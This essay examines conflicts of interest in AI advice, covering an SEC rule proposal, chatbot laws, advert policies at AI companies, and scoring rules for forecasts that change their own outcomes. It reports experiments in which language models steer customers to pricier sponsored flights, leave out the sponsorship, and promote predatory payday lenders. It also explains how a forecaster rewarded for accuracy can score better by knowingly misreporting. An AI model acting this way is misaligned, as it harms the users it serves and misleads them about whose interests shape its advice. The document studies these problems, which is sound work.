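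Advisors who bought bad funds for themselves probably believed their own advice, rather than buying the funds to persuade clients. Clients could see an advisor's portfolio only if the advisor chose to reveal it, and advisors went on investing in much the same way after they left the industry. If so, a ban on commissions would not have corrected many of their errors, although it might have stopped other advisors from recommending funds they knew to be poor.

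Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest as a cause of bad advice. They note that advisors in other firms and countries may behave differently, and that a firm with a conflict of interest could hire people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. They don't think the firms in their sample hired this way, because the advisors ran their own franchises and the firms did little to select them.

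AI would make it easier for a firm to find advisors who sincerely believe in its products. A brokerage could train twenty versions of a model and keep the one whose honest mistakes happened to favour the brokerage's own funds. That model would accurately report what it had learned and would gain nothing from any sale. But the brokerage's stake would still have shaped the advice, and a test of the model's honesty would not reveal this.

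### The SEC's attempt to cover software

In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules for brokers and investment advisors that use software to predict or guide what investors do. The commissioners voted three to two to issue the proposal, according to Powell (2023). One of the SEC's worries was that a firm's software could send the same biased recommendation to a large share of its customers through a chatbot or phone alerts, while a human advisor with a conflict of interest can mislead only a limited number of people.

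Under the proposal, a firm would have had to test its software for conflicts, and any weight on the firm's own interests would have counted as one. The firm would then have had to decide whether the conflict put its interests ahead of the investor's and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. The SEC thought disclosure alone might not be enough, because the technology was complex and because more information doesn't always help when the problem is psychological.

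In one of the SEC's examples, a firm's robo-adviser, a program that gives investment advice, steers customers towards the firm's own funds when cheaper or more suitable ones are available. The firm could eliminate the conflict by removing any data that would reveal to the program which funds are the firm's. Or it could neutralize the conflict by giving more weight to things that matter to the investor, such as cost, until the firm's interest no longer came first.

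Getting the weights right could be difficult. Suppose the program scores each fund for suitability and adds 5 points if it belongs to the firm. A house fund with a score of 80 would then beat a rival with 83. If the firm doubled the suitability scores but kept the bonus at 5, the rival would win by 166 to 165. But a rival with a score of 82 would still lose by 164 to 165, despite being more suitable. The firm could find such cases through A/B testing, which the SEC suggested, by running the program with and without the bonus and comparing the results. If a firm could not tell whether an opaque model put the firm's interests first, it would generally have had to assume that it did.

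In his *Statement on the Proposals*, Commissioner Uyeda (2023) said he could not support the plan because its definition of the technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet or a desk calculator. He argued that firms would waste countless hours documenting why their calculators had no conflicts of interest. He also considered the proposal unnecessary because the SEC had strengthened its rules on conflicts in 2019. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry*, industry groups expected the proposed rules to push firms out of brokerage, where almost all small investors get their advice.

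The complaint about calculators was a good reason to narrow the definition, but a weaker reason to reject the central idea that firms should have to remove a conflict's effect instead of merely disclosing the conflict. Uyeda himself thought that any proposal should address only gaps in the existing rules. The SEC never tried a narrower version. It withdrew the proposal, along with 13 others, in a notice of June 12, 2025, and any future rule would need a new proposal. The older duties remain, so an investment advisor that uses a model to recommend shares still owes its clients loyalty.

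### Laws for chatbots

Many American states have since moved to regulate chatbots, though mostly because of other dangers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Its headings for the bills' provisions include advertising and optimizing user engagement, but not loyalty to the user.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold ongoing conversations with their users. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that these laws mainly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, protect children and respond to users in crisis. The laws also prohibit false claims about licensed professional services.

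More laws followed that autumn. California now requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). New York's law, signed on October 28, forbids companion chatbots from using a dozen features with anyone under 18, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to sue developers who break it.

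California's new requirements for companion chatbots available to children also restrict advertising, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. Of all these provisions, the advertising restrictions come closest to a rule about stakes, because they limit one way the owner can profit from the conversation. They would do little for an adult who asked a chatbot whether her bank was safe. She might learn that she was talking to an AI but not who would gain if she moved her money. The Investment Advisers Act exempts genuine newspapers, so it probably wouldn't help readers of the newspaper's forecast either.

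### What changes when the advisor is a model

The Supreme Court wanted to avoid sorting out an advisor's motives, and its approach suits AI well. A court could ask who profits from a model's advice and whether the client knows, without deciding whether the model has motives at all.

A model is also easier to examine than a person. A firm can run an A/B test to see whether commission data affects a model's recommendations and delete the data if it does, whereas a human advisor can't forget which funds pay her a commission. If the model could still recognise the funds that pay commissions from their names or fees, or if earlier training had already taught it to prefer them, deleting the data would not help and the firm would have to retrain the model.

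When a judge recuses herself, the next judge has different investments and a different history. Replacing the newspaper's forecaster with a second copy would accomplish much less, because the copy would have the same owner and training, and so any stake that came from either. The newspaper would need a forecaster from a company with no interest in the bank, preferably one trained differently.

If an AI advisor disclosed a conflict of interest, people would still have to discount its advice, and they would probably find a machine's number as hard to ignore as a person's. They might feel less embarrassed about rejecting a machine's advice, but the die-roll experiment didn't test this because all its advisors were human. It is also uncertain whether a model would exaggerate more after a disclosure. A model has no obvious need to feel that it has given fair warning, but one trained to increase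 sales could learn to exaggerate more whenever a disclosure made customers cautious.

Punishment works least directly. A human advisor who fears losing her licence has a reason to be careful with the next client. A fine for bad AI advice falls on the owner, and the advice improves only if the owner changes the model or its instructions. The owner may decide that the fine is worth risking. If the newspaper's proprietor stood to make $2 million from a bank's collapse and had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, a $5 million fine would cost him $1.25 million on average, and the fine would have to exceed $8 million to make the scheme unprofitable. His chance of getting caught might be well below one in four, because a forecast that helped cause the run would look accurate afterwards.

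## Keeping the owner's commercial interests out of the advice

Many owners of chatbots want to earn money from what their chatbots recommend. A travel site may collect a commission on each ticket its assistant sells, and some companies that offer free chatbots now sell adverts to pay for them. The designer has to stop this income from changing the advice or give up the income.

### Where the money can get in

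The simplest way for commercial interests to enter the advice is through an instruction. A company that deploys a chatbot usually gives it a *system prompt*, a text that describes its job and that users normally don't see. If the company uses the system prompt to tell the model to favour certain airlines, the model must choose between the company's instruction and the customer's request.

A company could also train its model on promotional text, or reward it for sales, until it habitually recommended the company's products. The model would then have no instruction to weigh, and it might sincerely rate those products highest, as the Canadian advisors did with their expensive funds. A similar slant can arise without any payment. Zac and Gal found that chatbots steer shoppers towards established brands, whereas Amazon's own search tends to favour whatever sells most. The likely reason is that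 famous brands appear often in the chatbots' training text.

A company can also influence an answer by choosing what the model reads. Suppose a site has 40 flights to Mumbai and passes its model only the five that pay the highest commission. The model can compare those five fairly and still give bad advice, and nothing it receives reveals the conflict. Other sellers can also influence what a model reads. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies outside tools that serve adverts to the AI agents that use them, and Zac and Gal report that firms are testing how to make their web pages more visible in chatbots' recommendations.

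Finally, a company can leave the answer unchanged and place an advert next to it. A separate program chooses the advert, sometimes with a model's help. *LERA* (2026), for example, proposes an auction that combines a language model's judgement of each advert's relevance with the amounts that advertisers bid. If the model that writes the answer can't see the adverts, it can't take them into account, though the company still has advertising revenue to consider.

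Of these routes, an instruction gives the model the most explicit conflict between what two parties want. It is also the easiest for outsiders to test, because anyone can write a system prompt.

### A flight to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models from seven families play the assistant on a flight-booking site. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar timetables. One cost between $500 and $699, and the other, on an airline that sponsored the site, cost between $1,200 and $1,500. The system prompt encouraged favouritism only mildly, in one version through company guidelines that "recommend that you favour" the sponsors. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not distort the results. They ran 100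 trials for each combination of model, type of customer, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The sponsored flight cost about $750 more on average. If customers always took the advice, they would each pay about $620 extra with Grok and about $210 extra with Claude.

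Rewording the instruction made no significant difference, but the customer's apparent wealth did. The prompt described some customers as neurosurgeons or technology executives and others as fast-food or warehouse workers. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of the well-off customers and 49% of the others. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The flights are so alike that even a neurosurgeon gets almost nothing for the $750, so the difference is hard to defend on the grounds that the money matters less to her.

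To separate the customer's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the site would earn. They then fitted this formula to the answers:

P(sponsored flight) = σ(*α* + *β*(*c*₁ − *c*₂)/*w* + *γrc*₂)

Here *c*₁ is the price of the cheaper flight, *c*₂ the price of the sponsored one, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's baseline tendency is *α*, while *β* and *γ* measure how much it responds to the customer's loss and the company's gain. If the flights cost $600 and $1,300, the extra $700 is 35% of the wealth of a customer with $2,000 but 0.35% for one with $200,000. The company earns $13 on the sponsored flight at a commission of 1% and $260 at 20%.

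Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent. A later replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), found a clear example in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. With a 10% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 10% of customers who had $500 and 88% of those who had $200,000. Among the richest customers, raising the commission from 1% to 20% only changed the rate from 93% to 90%. A salesman on commission would have pushed harder as his share grew, but the model behaved more like an employee who follows a manager's suggestion as long as the customer can apparently afford it.

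The models in the original study still recommended the more expensive flight 21% of the time on average when customers could afford only the cheaper one, and about 32% of the time when they could afford neither.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence that told the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though often still at rates well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, frequently above 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often, whichever side the sentence favoured. A site that added such a sentence would have to test the result, because models don't reliably respond to an instruction as its wording suggests.

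### What the models left out

In another experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked the assistant to book it. Every model still brought up the sponsored flight in at least some trials. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them, and GPT-5.1 in more than 80%. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when the models brought up the sponsored flight, on average they omitted its price 21% of the time and its sponsorship 65% of the time.

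The models that recommended sponsors least were not always the most open about sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship about 98% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast, which promoted sponsors the most, left it out in fewer than 40% of cases. The system prompt neither required nor forbade disclosure, so these omissions don't show that any model meant to hide something. Even so, the customer isn't told about the sponsorship, and the researchers note that this might break US rules on deceptive advertising.

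The most serious result concerned payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans to people who need money. The user might be a few hundred dollars behind on rent, or unable to buy insulin for a younger brother. In the system prompt, the researchers named two lenders as sponsors and told the model to promote them when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit", which left it free to ignore them. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of its answers. The other nine models in the researchers' plot recommended them at least 60% of the time, and some did every time, although the models could identify both lenders as predatory without looking anything up.

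Safety training can evidently prevent this, since one model nearly always declined. But a model can rarely promote one kind of sponsor and still often promote another. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service to students whose maths problem it had just solved, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 25% of its answers. A developer that tested only homework help would have concluded that GPT-5.1 was safer.

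### How far the results reach

Following instructions is a reasonable defence for showing a sponsored flight, provided the customer knows why she is seeing it. A shop may ask its staff to mention the house brand, and a travel site may ask its assistant to feature its partners. The defence is much weaker when the models leave out the sponsorship without being asked to, or recommend a predatory loan under an instruction that mentioned only the user's benefit.

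Giving a model an explicit instruction is also an artificial way to test products already in use. It measures what the model would do if its owner asked it to favour the owner's interests, but the public rarely knows what an owner has asked for. The 50% figure for GPT-5.1 is therefore no evidence that ChatGPT favours OpenAI's advertisers. A low figure also offers little protection, because a determined company could write a firmer instruction, retrain the model or keep the cheaper flight off the list.

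Maier and colleagues replicated the experiments on ten open models and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. Two of them, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B, came out in February and April 2026 and recommended it 81% and 73% of the time, so the problem had not disappeared from newer models. Maier and colleagues did not test any Claude, Gemini or Grok models, and they had no access to GPT-5.1.

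Both teams used another language model as a judge to classify the answers, and their exact rates depend heavily on which model is the judge. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time with GPT-4o as judge, but 71% of the time when the smaller GPT-4o mini classified the same answers. Judging whether an answer had concealed a sponsorship was harder still. Concealment at first looked very rare because the judge could see the model's private reasoning and mistakenly counted the word "sponsor" there as disclosure to the customer. Differences as large as the one between Grok and Claude are probably real despite these problems, but a difference of ten points between two models might not be.

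The replication also reproduced the payday-loan result, counting 958 of 1,000 answers from the open models and all 200 from the OpenAI models as promotions. But it counted any answer containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the answer advised against one. Maier and colleagues read 30 random answers and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. A sample of 30 could easily miss an error several times that size, though not one large enough to overturn the finding.

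### What users can do, and what they notice

Maier and colleagues then tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a short request to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. By comparison, telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer had reduced its rate from 45% to 26%.

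The request to pick the cheapest flight may account for most of the drop, although the paper's title credits the table. Another request, which set the same rule without asking for a table, brought the open models down to 2.4%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel advisor, which set no rule, left them at 20%. A customer who can say exactly what she wants is hard to steer, but someone who asks which bank is safest, or what to do about overdue rent, has no such rule to give. A table also can't include a flight that the site never passed to the model.

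The customer also has to suspect that she needs protection. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) describe an experiment in which 179 people used one of three chatbots for everyday tasks. One was ordinary, one included product suggestions in its answers without saying so, and one labelled its suggestions as sponsored. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. Half of the people who saw labelled adverts said they had not noticed any advertising. The adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many participants found the answers with adverts friendlier and preferred them.

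Distrusting a chatbot may not protect people much either. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. People who used a chatbot spent more than people who used ordinary search. Those whose chatbot was instructed to steer them towards more expensive goods spent the most, over one euro more on average. The clothes they bought had no better ratings. The chatbot users spent more even though they trusted their source less than the searchers did, much as people in the die-roll experiment followed advice they distrusted.

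### What the companies promise

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). By August the adverts had reached Britain, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

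OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its *Ads in ChatGPT* says that adverts run on systems separate from the chat model and appear below the answer with a label. By default the model can't see them. If a user chooses to show it an advert and asks about it, OpenAI promises that the advertiser has no influence over the reply. The system that picks adverts considers their relevance to the conversation and how much advertisers bid. It places none near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

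In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI makes a broader commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It also promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The second promise would not cover a travel site that built an assistant on an OpenAI model and wrote its own system prompt, the situation Wu and colleagues simulated.

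In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic rules out adverts in Claude, promising no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements that users didn't ask for. It argues that even adverts kept separate from Claude's answers would reward the company for keeping people talking, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also expects advertising incentives to grow once a company's revenue targets depend on them. Anthropic has its own reasons to contrast itself with OpenAI, a competitor, and it leaves open the possibility of changing the policy, though it says it would explain why.

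Google is somewhere between the two. It shows adverts in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and describes a shopping format that appears below the ordinary results with a "Sponsored" label. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced further formats built with its Gemini models. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for adverts in the separate Gemini app, according to 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates ‘no plans’ for Gemini ads*. Within months another executive, Nick Fox, said Google was "not ruling them out", as Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini* reports.

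Altman and Google both changed their minds, which suggests that a statement about present plans is little help to someone choosing a long-term advisor. A published rule is somewhat better, because outsiders can at least notice when the company changes it.

### Three designs

A company can include labelled sponsored content in the AI's answers, show adverts that the model can't see, or refuse sponsors altogether.

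Labelled sponsorship protects the user least. The model still has an incentive to favour the sponsor, the user may miss the label, and disclosure can backfire even when people notice it, as happened in the experiments with human advisors. If a company chooses this design anyway, it should label sponsors with ordinary software rather than rely on the model. The company knows which airlines pay it, so the software can label their names every time.

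Keeping adverts away from the model is much better, because no advertiser can then get a kinder answer by paying more. But the company still has a stake in the model's answers, because ChatGPT's adverts depend on the conversation, which includes the model's replies. Suppose a user asks why her flat is cold, and the model can suggest either sealing the window frames or buying a heater. Suppose also that an advert for sealing tape earns the company 5 cents and one for a heater earns 40. A version of the model that suggests the heater in 60 of every 100 such conversations brings in $26, and one that suggests it in 30 brings in $15.50. A manager who compared the two by revenue would keep the one that suggests more heaters, even though neither was shown an advert. In the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, the outer layer of training similarly kept the learners that changed their users.

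So the separation works only if the company also keeps advertising revenue out of its decisions about training and about which version to release. OpenAI's commitment not to optimise answers for revenue addresses this, but outsiders would find it hard to check. Comparing ChatGPT's answers to the same questions with and without adverts would reveal an instruction given only to users who see adverts, but not a slant acquired in training if both groups used the same model. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but many of Tang and Shin's participants preferred the answers with adverts, so trust is a poor test of whether answers have changed.

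Refusing adverts removes that revenue from the manager's comparison. Somebody still has to pay for the service, and OpenAI argues that adverts let more people use better models for free. Its free users can turn adverts off, but they then get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation. A company funded by subscriptions also has a stake, because it wants people to renew, and a flattering chatbot may help with that. But this stake is the same whichever airline or bank the user asks about, so it gives the company less reason to favour one answer over another.

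A travel site that depends on commissions can't easily refuse sponsors, but it could borrow the best part of the second design by giving its model every flight without saying which airlines pay. It would add a sponsor's advert beside the recommendation only after the model had made it. Sponsors would then be buying space on the page but no influence over the advice, so they would probably pay less.

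## Scoring a forecaster whose forecast changes the outcome

The newspaper could sell its bank shares, refuse all adverts and reward its forecaster only for accuracy. Some developers already train forecasting models similarly. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) penalized a language model by the squared distance between its forecast and the outcome, and *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty on questions that already have an answer. The penalty is safe for those questions because a forecast can't change their answers. But if readers react to the forecast, the forecaster can also score better by making the outcome easier to predict. The best-scoring forecast is then usually one that the forecaster knows to be wrong.

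### Why honesty pays when the forecast has no influence

Let *p* be the reported probability of an event and *q* its true probability, as far as the forecaster can tell. The quadratic score used by Oesterheld and colleagues is 1 minus twice the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Its expected value splits into two parts:

*S*(*p*, *q*) = [*q*² + (1 − *q*)²] − 2(*p* − *q*)²

The part in square brackets measures how predictable the event is. It equals 1 if the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and one half if the event has a 50% chance of happening. The other part is the penalty for misreporting. A forecaster with no influence over *q* can change only the penalty, so its best report is *p* = *q*.

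The expected logarithmic score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which splits in the same way. The main practical difference is that a forecaster that announces 100% and turns out to be wrong loses an infinite amount under the logarithmic score, but only a fixed amount under the quadratic one.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a proof that covers every proper scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event, one can draw it as a graph with the true probability on the horizontal axis and the expected score on the vertical axis. Each possible report is a straight line, because its expected score is a weighted average of its scores under the two outcomes. Under the quadratic score, for example, a report of 70% scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, so its line rises from 0.02 to 0.82. The expected scores of honest reports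 form a curve that bends upwards. Each report's line touches this curve where the true probability equals the report, and lies below it everywhere else. The honest report therefore has the highest expected score, whatever the true probability is.

The slope of the line is a stake in the outcome. A forecaster that has announced 70% will score 0.80 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't, as if it had bet on the event. This stake is harmless as long as the forecaster can't affect the event. Only a report of 50% gets the same quadratic score either way.

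### Giving the forecast some influence

Now suppose the fixed point is 70% and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by 0.2 percentage points. Announcing 80%, for instance, would make the true probability 72%. The table splits the quadratic score for each of four possible reports into its two parts.

| Report | True probability afterwards | Predictability | Cost of misreporting | Expected score |
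|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.591 | 0.006 | 0.585 |
| 85% | 73% | 0.606 | 0.029 | 0.577 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.635 | 0.115 | 0.520 |

The best report is about 76.7%. Replacing *q* in the formula with 0.7 + 0.2(*p* − 0.7) gives an expected score of −1.2*p*² + 1.84*p* − 0.12, which is highest at *p* = 1.84/2.4.

A slight exaggeration raises the forecaster's score. Moving the report from 70% to 71% adds about 0.0016 by making the event more predictable and subtracts only about 0.0001 for the loss of accuracy. That penalty grows with the square of the error, and at 76.7% further exaggeration no longer raises the score. Under the logarithmic score, the best report is similar, at about 75.2%.

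In this example the forecaster improves its score by less than 1%, and one that didn't search carefully might never find the improvement. With more influence the distortion becomes severe. Suppose each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by half a point, and the fixed point is 51%. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy, as measured by the quadratic score, would then report 100%. The true probability would be 75.5%, whereas a report of 51% would have matched the true probability exactly.

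A forecaster can also improve its expected score by understating its confidence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers elections in which a confident forecast makes the result closer because the favourite's supporters stay at home. Under Chan's formula for this effect, a candidate who would have a 70% chance without any forecast has a fixed point of about 67.5%. The report with the best expected score is about 65%, which leaves the true probability at about 68%. Reporting below the fixed point scores better because it keeps the outcome more predictable.

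### What the score rewards in the bank run

If the bank's forecaster had to choose one of the three fixed points, it would be indifferent between 10% and 90%, because each scores 0.82 under the quadratic score, compared with 0.52 for 60%.

A forecaster free to report any number would score highest by announcing that a run is certain, which is not a fixed point. Under the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues use for the depositors' reactions, that announcement makes the true probability of a run 94.6% and earns a score of 0.892. Announcing that a run is impossible makes the true probability 8.1% and earns 0.838.

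The forecaster prefers the run because of how the invented depositors react, and with a different formula it might prefer to reassure them. Nobody at the newspaper would have chosen either result. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster would not claim certainty, but its best report would still be about 97%, which makes the true probability about 94%.

### Whether a better formula would help

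Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases in which the only fixed point isn't the best report. They also showed that such cases are typical. If the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth responses, the chance that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero.

The 70% example shows why. At a fixed point, a tiny misreport loses the forecaster almost nothing through inaccuracy, so it raises the expected score unless its effect on the outcome brings no gain. With two outcomes, there is no gain only by coincidence, when either a small change in the forecast doesn't affect the probabilities at exactly that point or the honest-score curve is flat there, as the quadratic score's curve is at 50%.

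They also bounded how wrong the best report can be. The gap between the report and the resulting true probability is at most the forecast's influence, multiplied by the slope of the honest-score curve and divided by its curvature. For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic score, the gap is at most half the influence. If each point of forecast moves the true probability by 0.2 points, the limit is 10 points. The gap reaches that limit when the fixed point is 87.5%, where the best report is 100% and the true probability becomes 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the limit would be about 4.5 points.

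The bound suggests that, for yes-or-no questions, a rule whose curve bends very sharply compared with its slope will keep the error small. With an exponential curve, where the honest score is e^(*Kp*)/*K*, the slope divided by the curvature is 1/*K*, so a large enough *K* makes the error as small as one likes. With *K* = 20, the best report in the 70% example falls from 76.7% to 71.25%, one point above the true probability that results.

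The drawback is that the rewards become very uneven. With *K* = 20, the same small misreport reduces the reward about 9 million times as much when the true probability is 90% as when it is 10%. If a human forecaster lost one cent for the mistake at 10%, they would lose about $89,000 for it at 90%. Training a model on such a score would hardly reward it for learning to forecast unlikely events well. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

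The exponential rule also gives a higher score at a high fixed point than at a low one, so the bank's forecaster would no longer be indifferent between 10% and 90% and would prefer the run. The newspaper could reverse the curve to make the forecaster prefer the bank's survival, which sounds better, but it would then be deliberately giving the forecaster a stake in the outcome.

For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When there are only two, a misreport and its effect both shift probability between the same two outcomes, so a steep enough penalty can keep the forecaster close to the truth. But suppose the bank might survive, be bought by a rival or fail. The forecaster might shift probability between survival and a takeover, and news of that forecast might change the chance of failure. The proof uses a response of this kind,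 in which a misreport in one direction moves the true probabilities in another. When the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 ways the world could respond to a forecast over five outcomes. They dropped 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. In the other 948, the best report under the quadratic score differed from the resulting true probabilities by an average straight-line distance of 0.10, equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the error was equivalent to moving about 10 points or more. The size of the error depended somewhat more on how lopsided the fixed point was than on how much influence the forecast had.

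The simulations suggest that large errors don't require a specially designed example, but they don't show how wrong a newspaper's forecaster would be. In the average simulated world, the true probabilities could move a little over half as far as the forecast did, and few published forecasts have nearly that much influence.

### Paying only for the gap

A forecaster has a reason to exaggerate because its score depends partly on how predictable the event is. If it were scored only on the gap between its forecast and the true probability, every fixed point, where the two are equal, would earn the same score, and no other report would do better. An ordinary scoring rule can't measure this gap because it uses a single outcome. Its expected value for a given report is therefore a straight line in the true probability, whereas the squared gap is a curve.

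*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves a general impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules and proposes two solutions. One is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. The other is to score the forecaster using an estimate, correct on average, of the gap between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes it produces.

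Such an estimate is easy to construct when the same forecast applies to many independent cases. Suppose a clinic tells each patient the probability *p* that patients like them will keep their next appointment. For two of these patients, let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be 1 if the patient comes and 0 if not. The product (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) equals (*p* − *q*)² on average. The clinic can use this product as the penalty, so that the forecaster gains nothing by making patients more predictable.

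The bank's forecaster can't be scored this way, because the bank either suffers a run that week or doesn't, and no second, independent bank has the same depositors and forecast. The method would also leave the forecaster indifferent among 10%, 60% and 90%, so it would restore accuracy without determining which of these accurate forecasts the forecaster publishes.

### Learners that take the response as given

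So far the forecaster has looked for the report with the highest expected score, taking into account the report's effect on the outcome. Such a report is called *performatively optimal*. A report is *performatively stable* if it has the highest expected score when the outcome's probability is held fixed at the value that report produces. If *f*(*p*) is the true probability after a report of *p*, an optimal report maximises *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)), while a stable report *p*\* maximises *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*\*)) over *p*. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points of *f*.

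Some ordinary ways of learning lead to stable reports. Suppose the forecaster in the 70% example first announces 100%. The event then happens 76% of the time, so the developer retrains the forecaster to say 76%. The event then happens 71.2% of the time, and 70.2% after another retraining, until the forecasts settle at 70%. Each retraining matches the forecast to the frequency that the last forecast produced, without accounting for the effect of the new one.

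Gradient descent on individual outcomes has a similar effect. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain that each adjustment treats the outcome as given and moves only the forecast towards it. If a model reported 76.7%, the event would happen only 71.3% of the time, so training would keep lowering the forecast. Under suitable conditions, the process converges to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly find that prices in prediction markets end up close to a fixed point if each trader has little effect on the market.

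At the bank, repeated retraining lowers the forecast to 10% if it starts at 59%, and raises it to 90% if it starts at 61%. Forecasts near 60% move away from it because the depositors magnify small differences there. This forecaster is an improvement on the score-maximiser because it doesn't choose between a run and survival to improve its score. But whether the depositors' bank fails could still depend on an accident of where the model started. Treutlein and Hudson therefore consider such forecasters only relatively safe, and think the safest ones would predict things they can't influence.

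A developer can lose this advantage by changing the training method. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, try different forecasts and reinforce the ones that score well. Treutlein and Hudson point out that if each trial forecast produces its own outcome, these methods will favour the performatively optimal report, since a forecast that made its outcome more predictable will tend to have scored better. The same can happen if the model learns to estimate the score of each possible forecast and picks the one with the highest estimate. It can also happen if the developer searches over training settings and keeps the version with the best total score, even if gradient descent trained every version.

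How much this matters for current systems depends on how they are trained. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains forecasting agents on live questions with a policy-gradient method and a squared-error reward. It scores several forecasts of the same question against the same real outcome and reinforces those that do better than the others. A more predictable outcome would raise the whole group's scores, so most of the reward for predictability should cancel out. The newspaper would lose this protection if it published one forecast per question and reinforced the forecasts that scored best across questions.

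When the training method rewards only fixed points, a developer would still have to test the trained model, because it may behave differently once people act on its forecasts.

### Audits

An employer might instead investigate forecasts and fine the forecaster for misreporting. In Chan's model, the expected fine grows with the distance between the report and the probability the event would have had without the forecaster's influence. In the 70% example, if the expected fine equals the squared misreport, measured in the same units as the squared penalty for inaccuracy, the forecaster's best report falls from 76.7% to 72.5%. A fine five times as large lowers it to 70.7%.

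No fine of this kind brings the forecast all the way to 70%, because the expected fine for a very small misreport is close to zero, while the gain from influence is not. Chan proves that audits can't make honest reporting the best strategy under any strictly proper scoring rule, except when the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Chan's remedy is to give the forecaster a fixed reward whatever the outcome, instead of rewarding accuracy. Only the audit can then affect its reward, so it does best by reporting honestly. Many human experts work roughly this way. A salaried economist at a central bank earns nothing extra when her forecast comes true, but she might lose her job if an investigation found that she had made it up.

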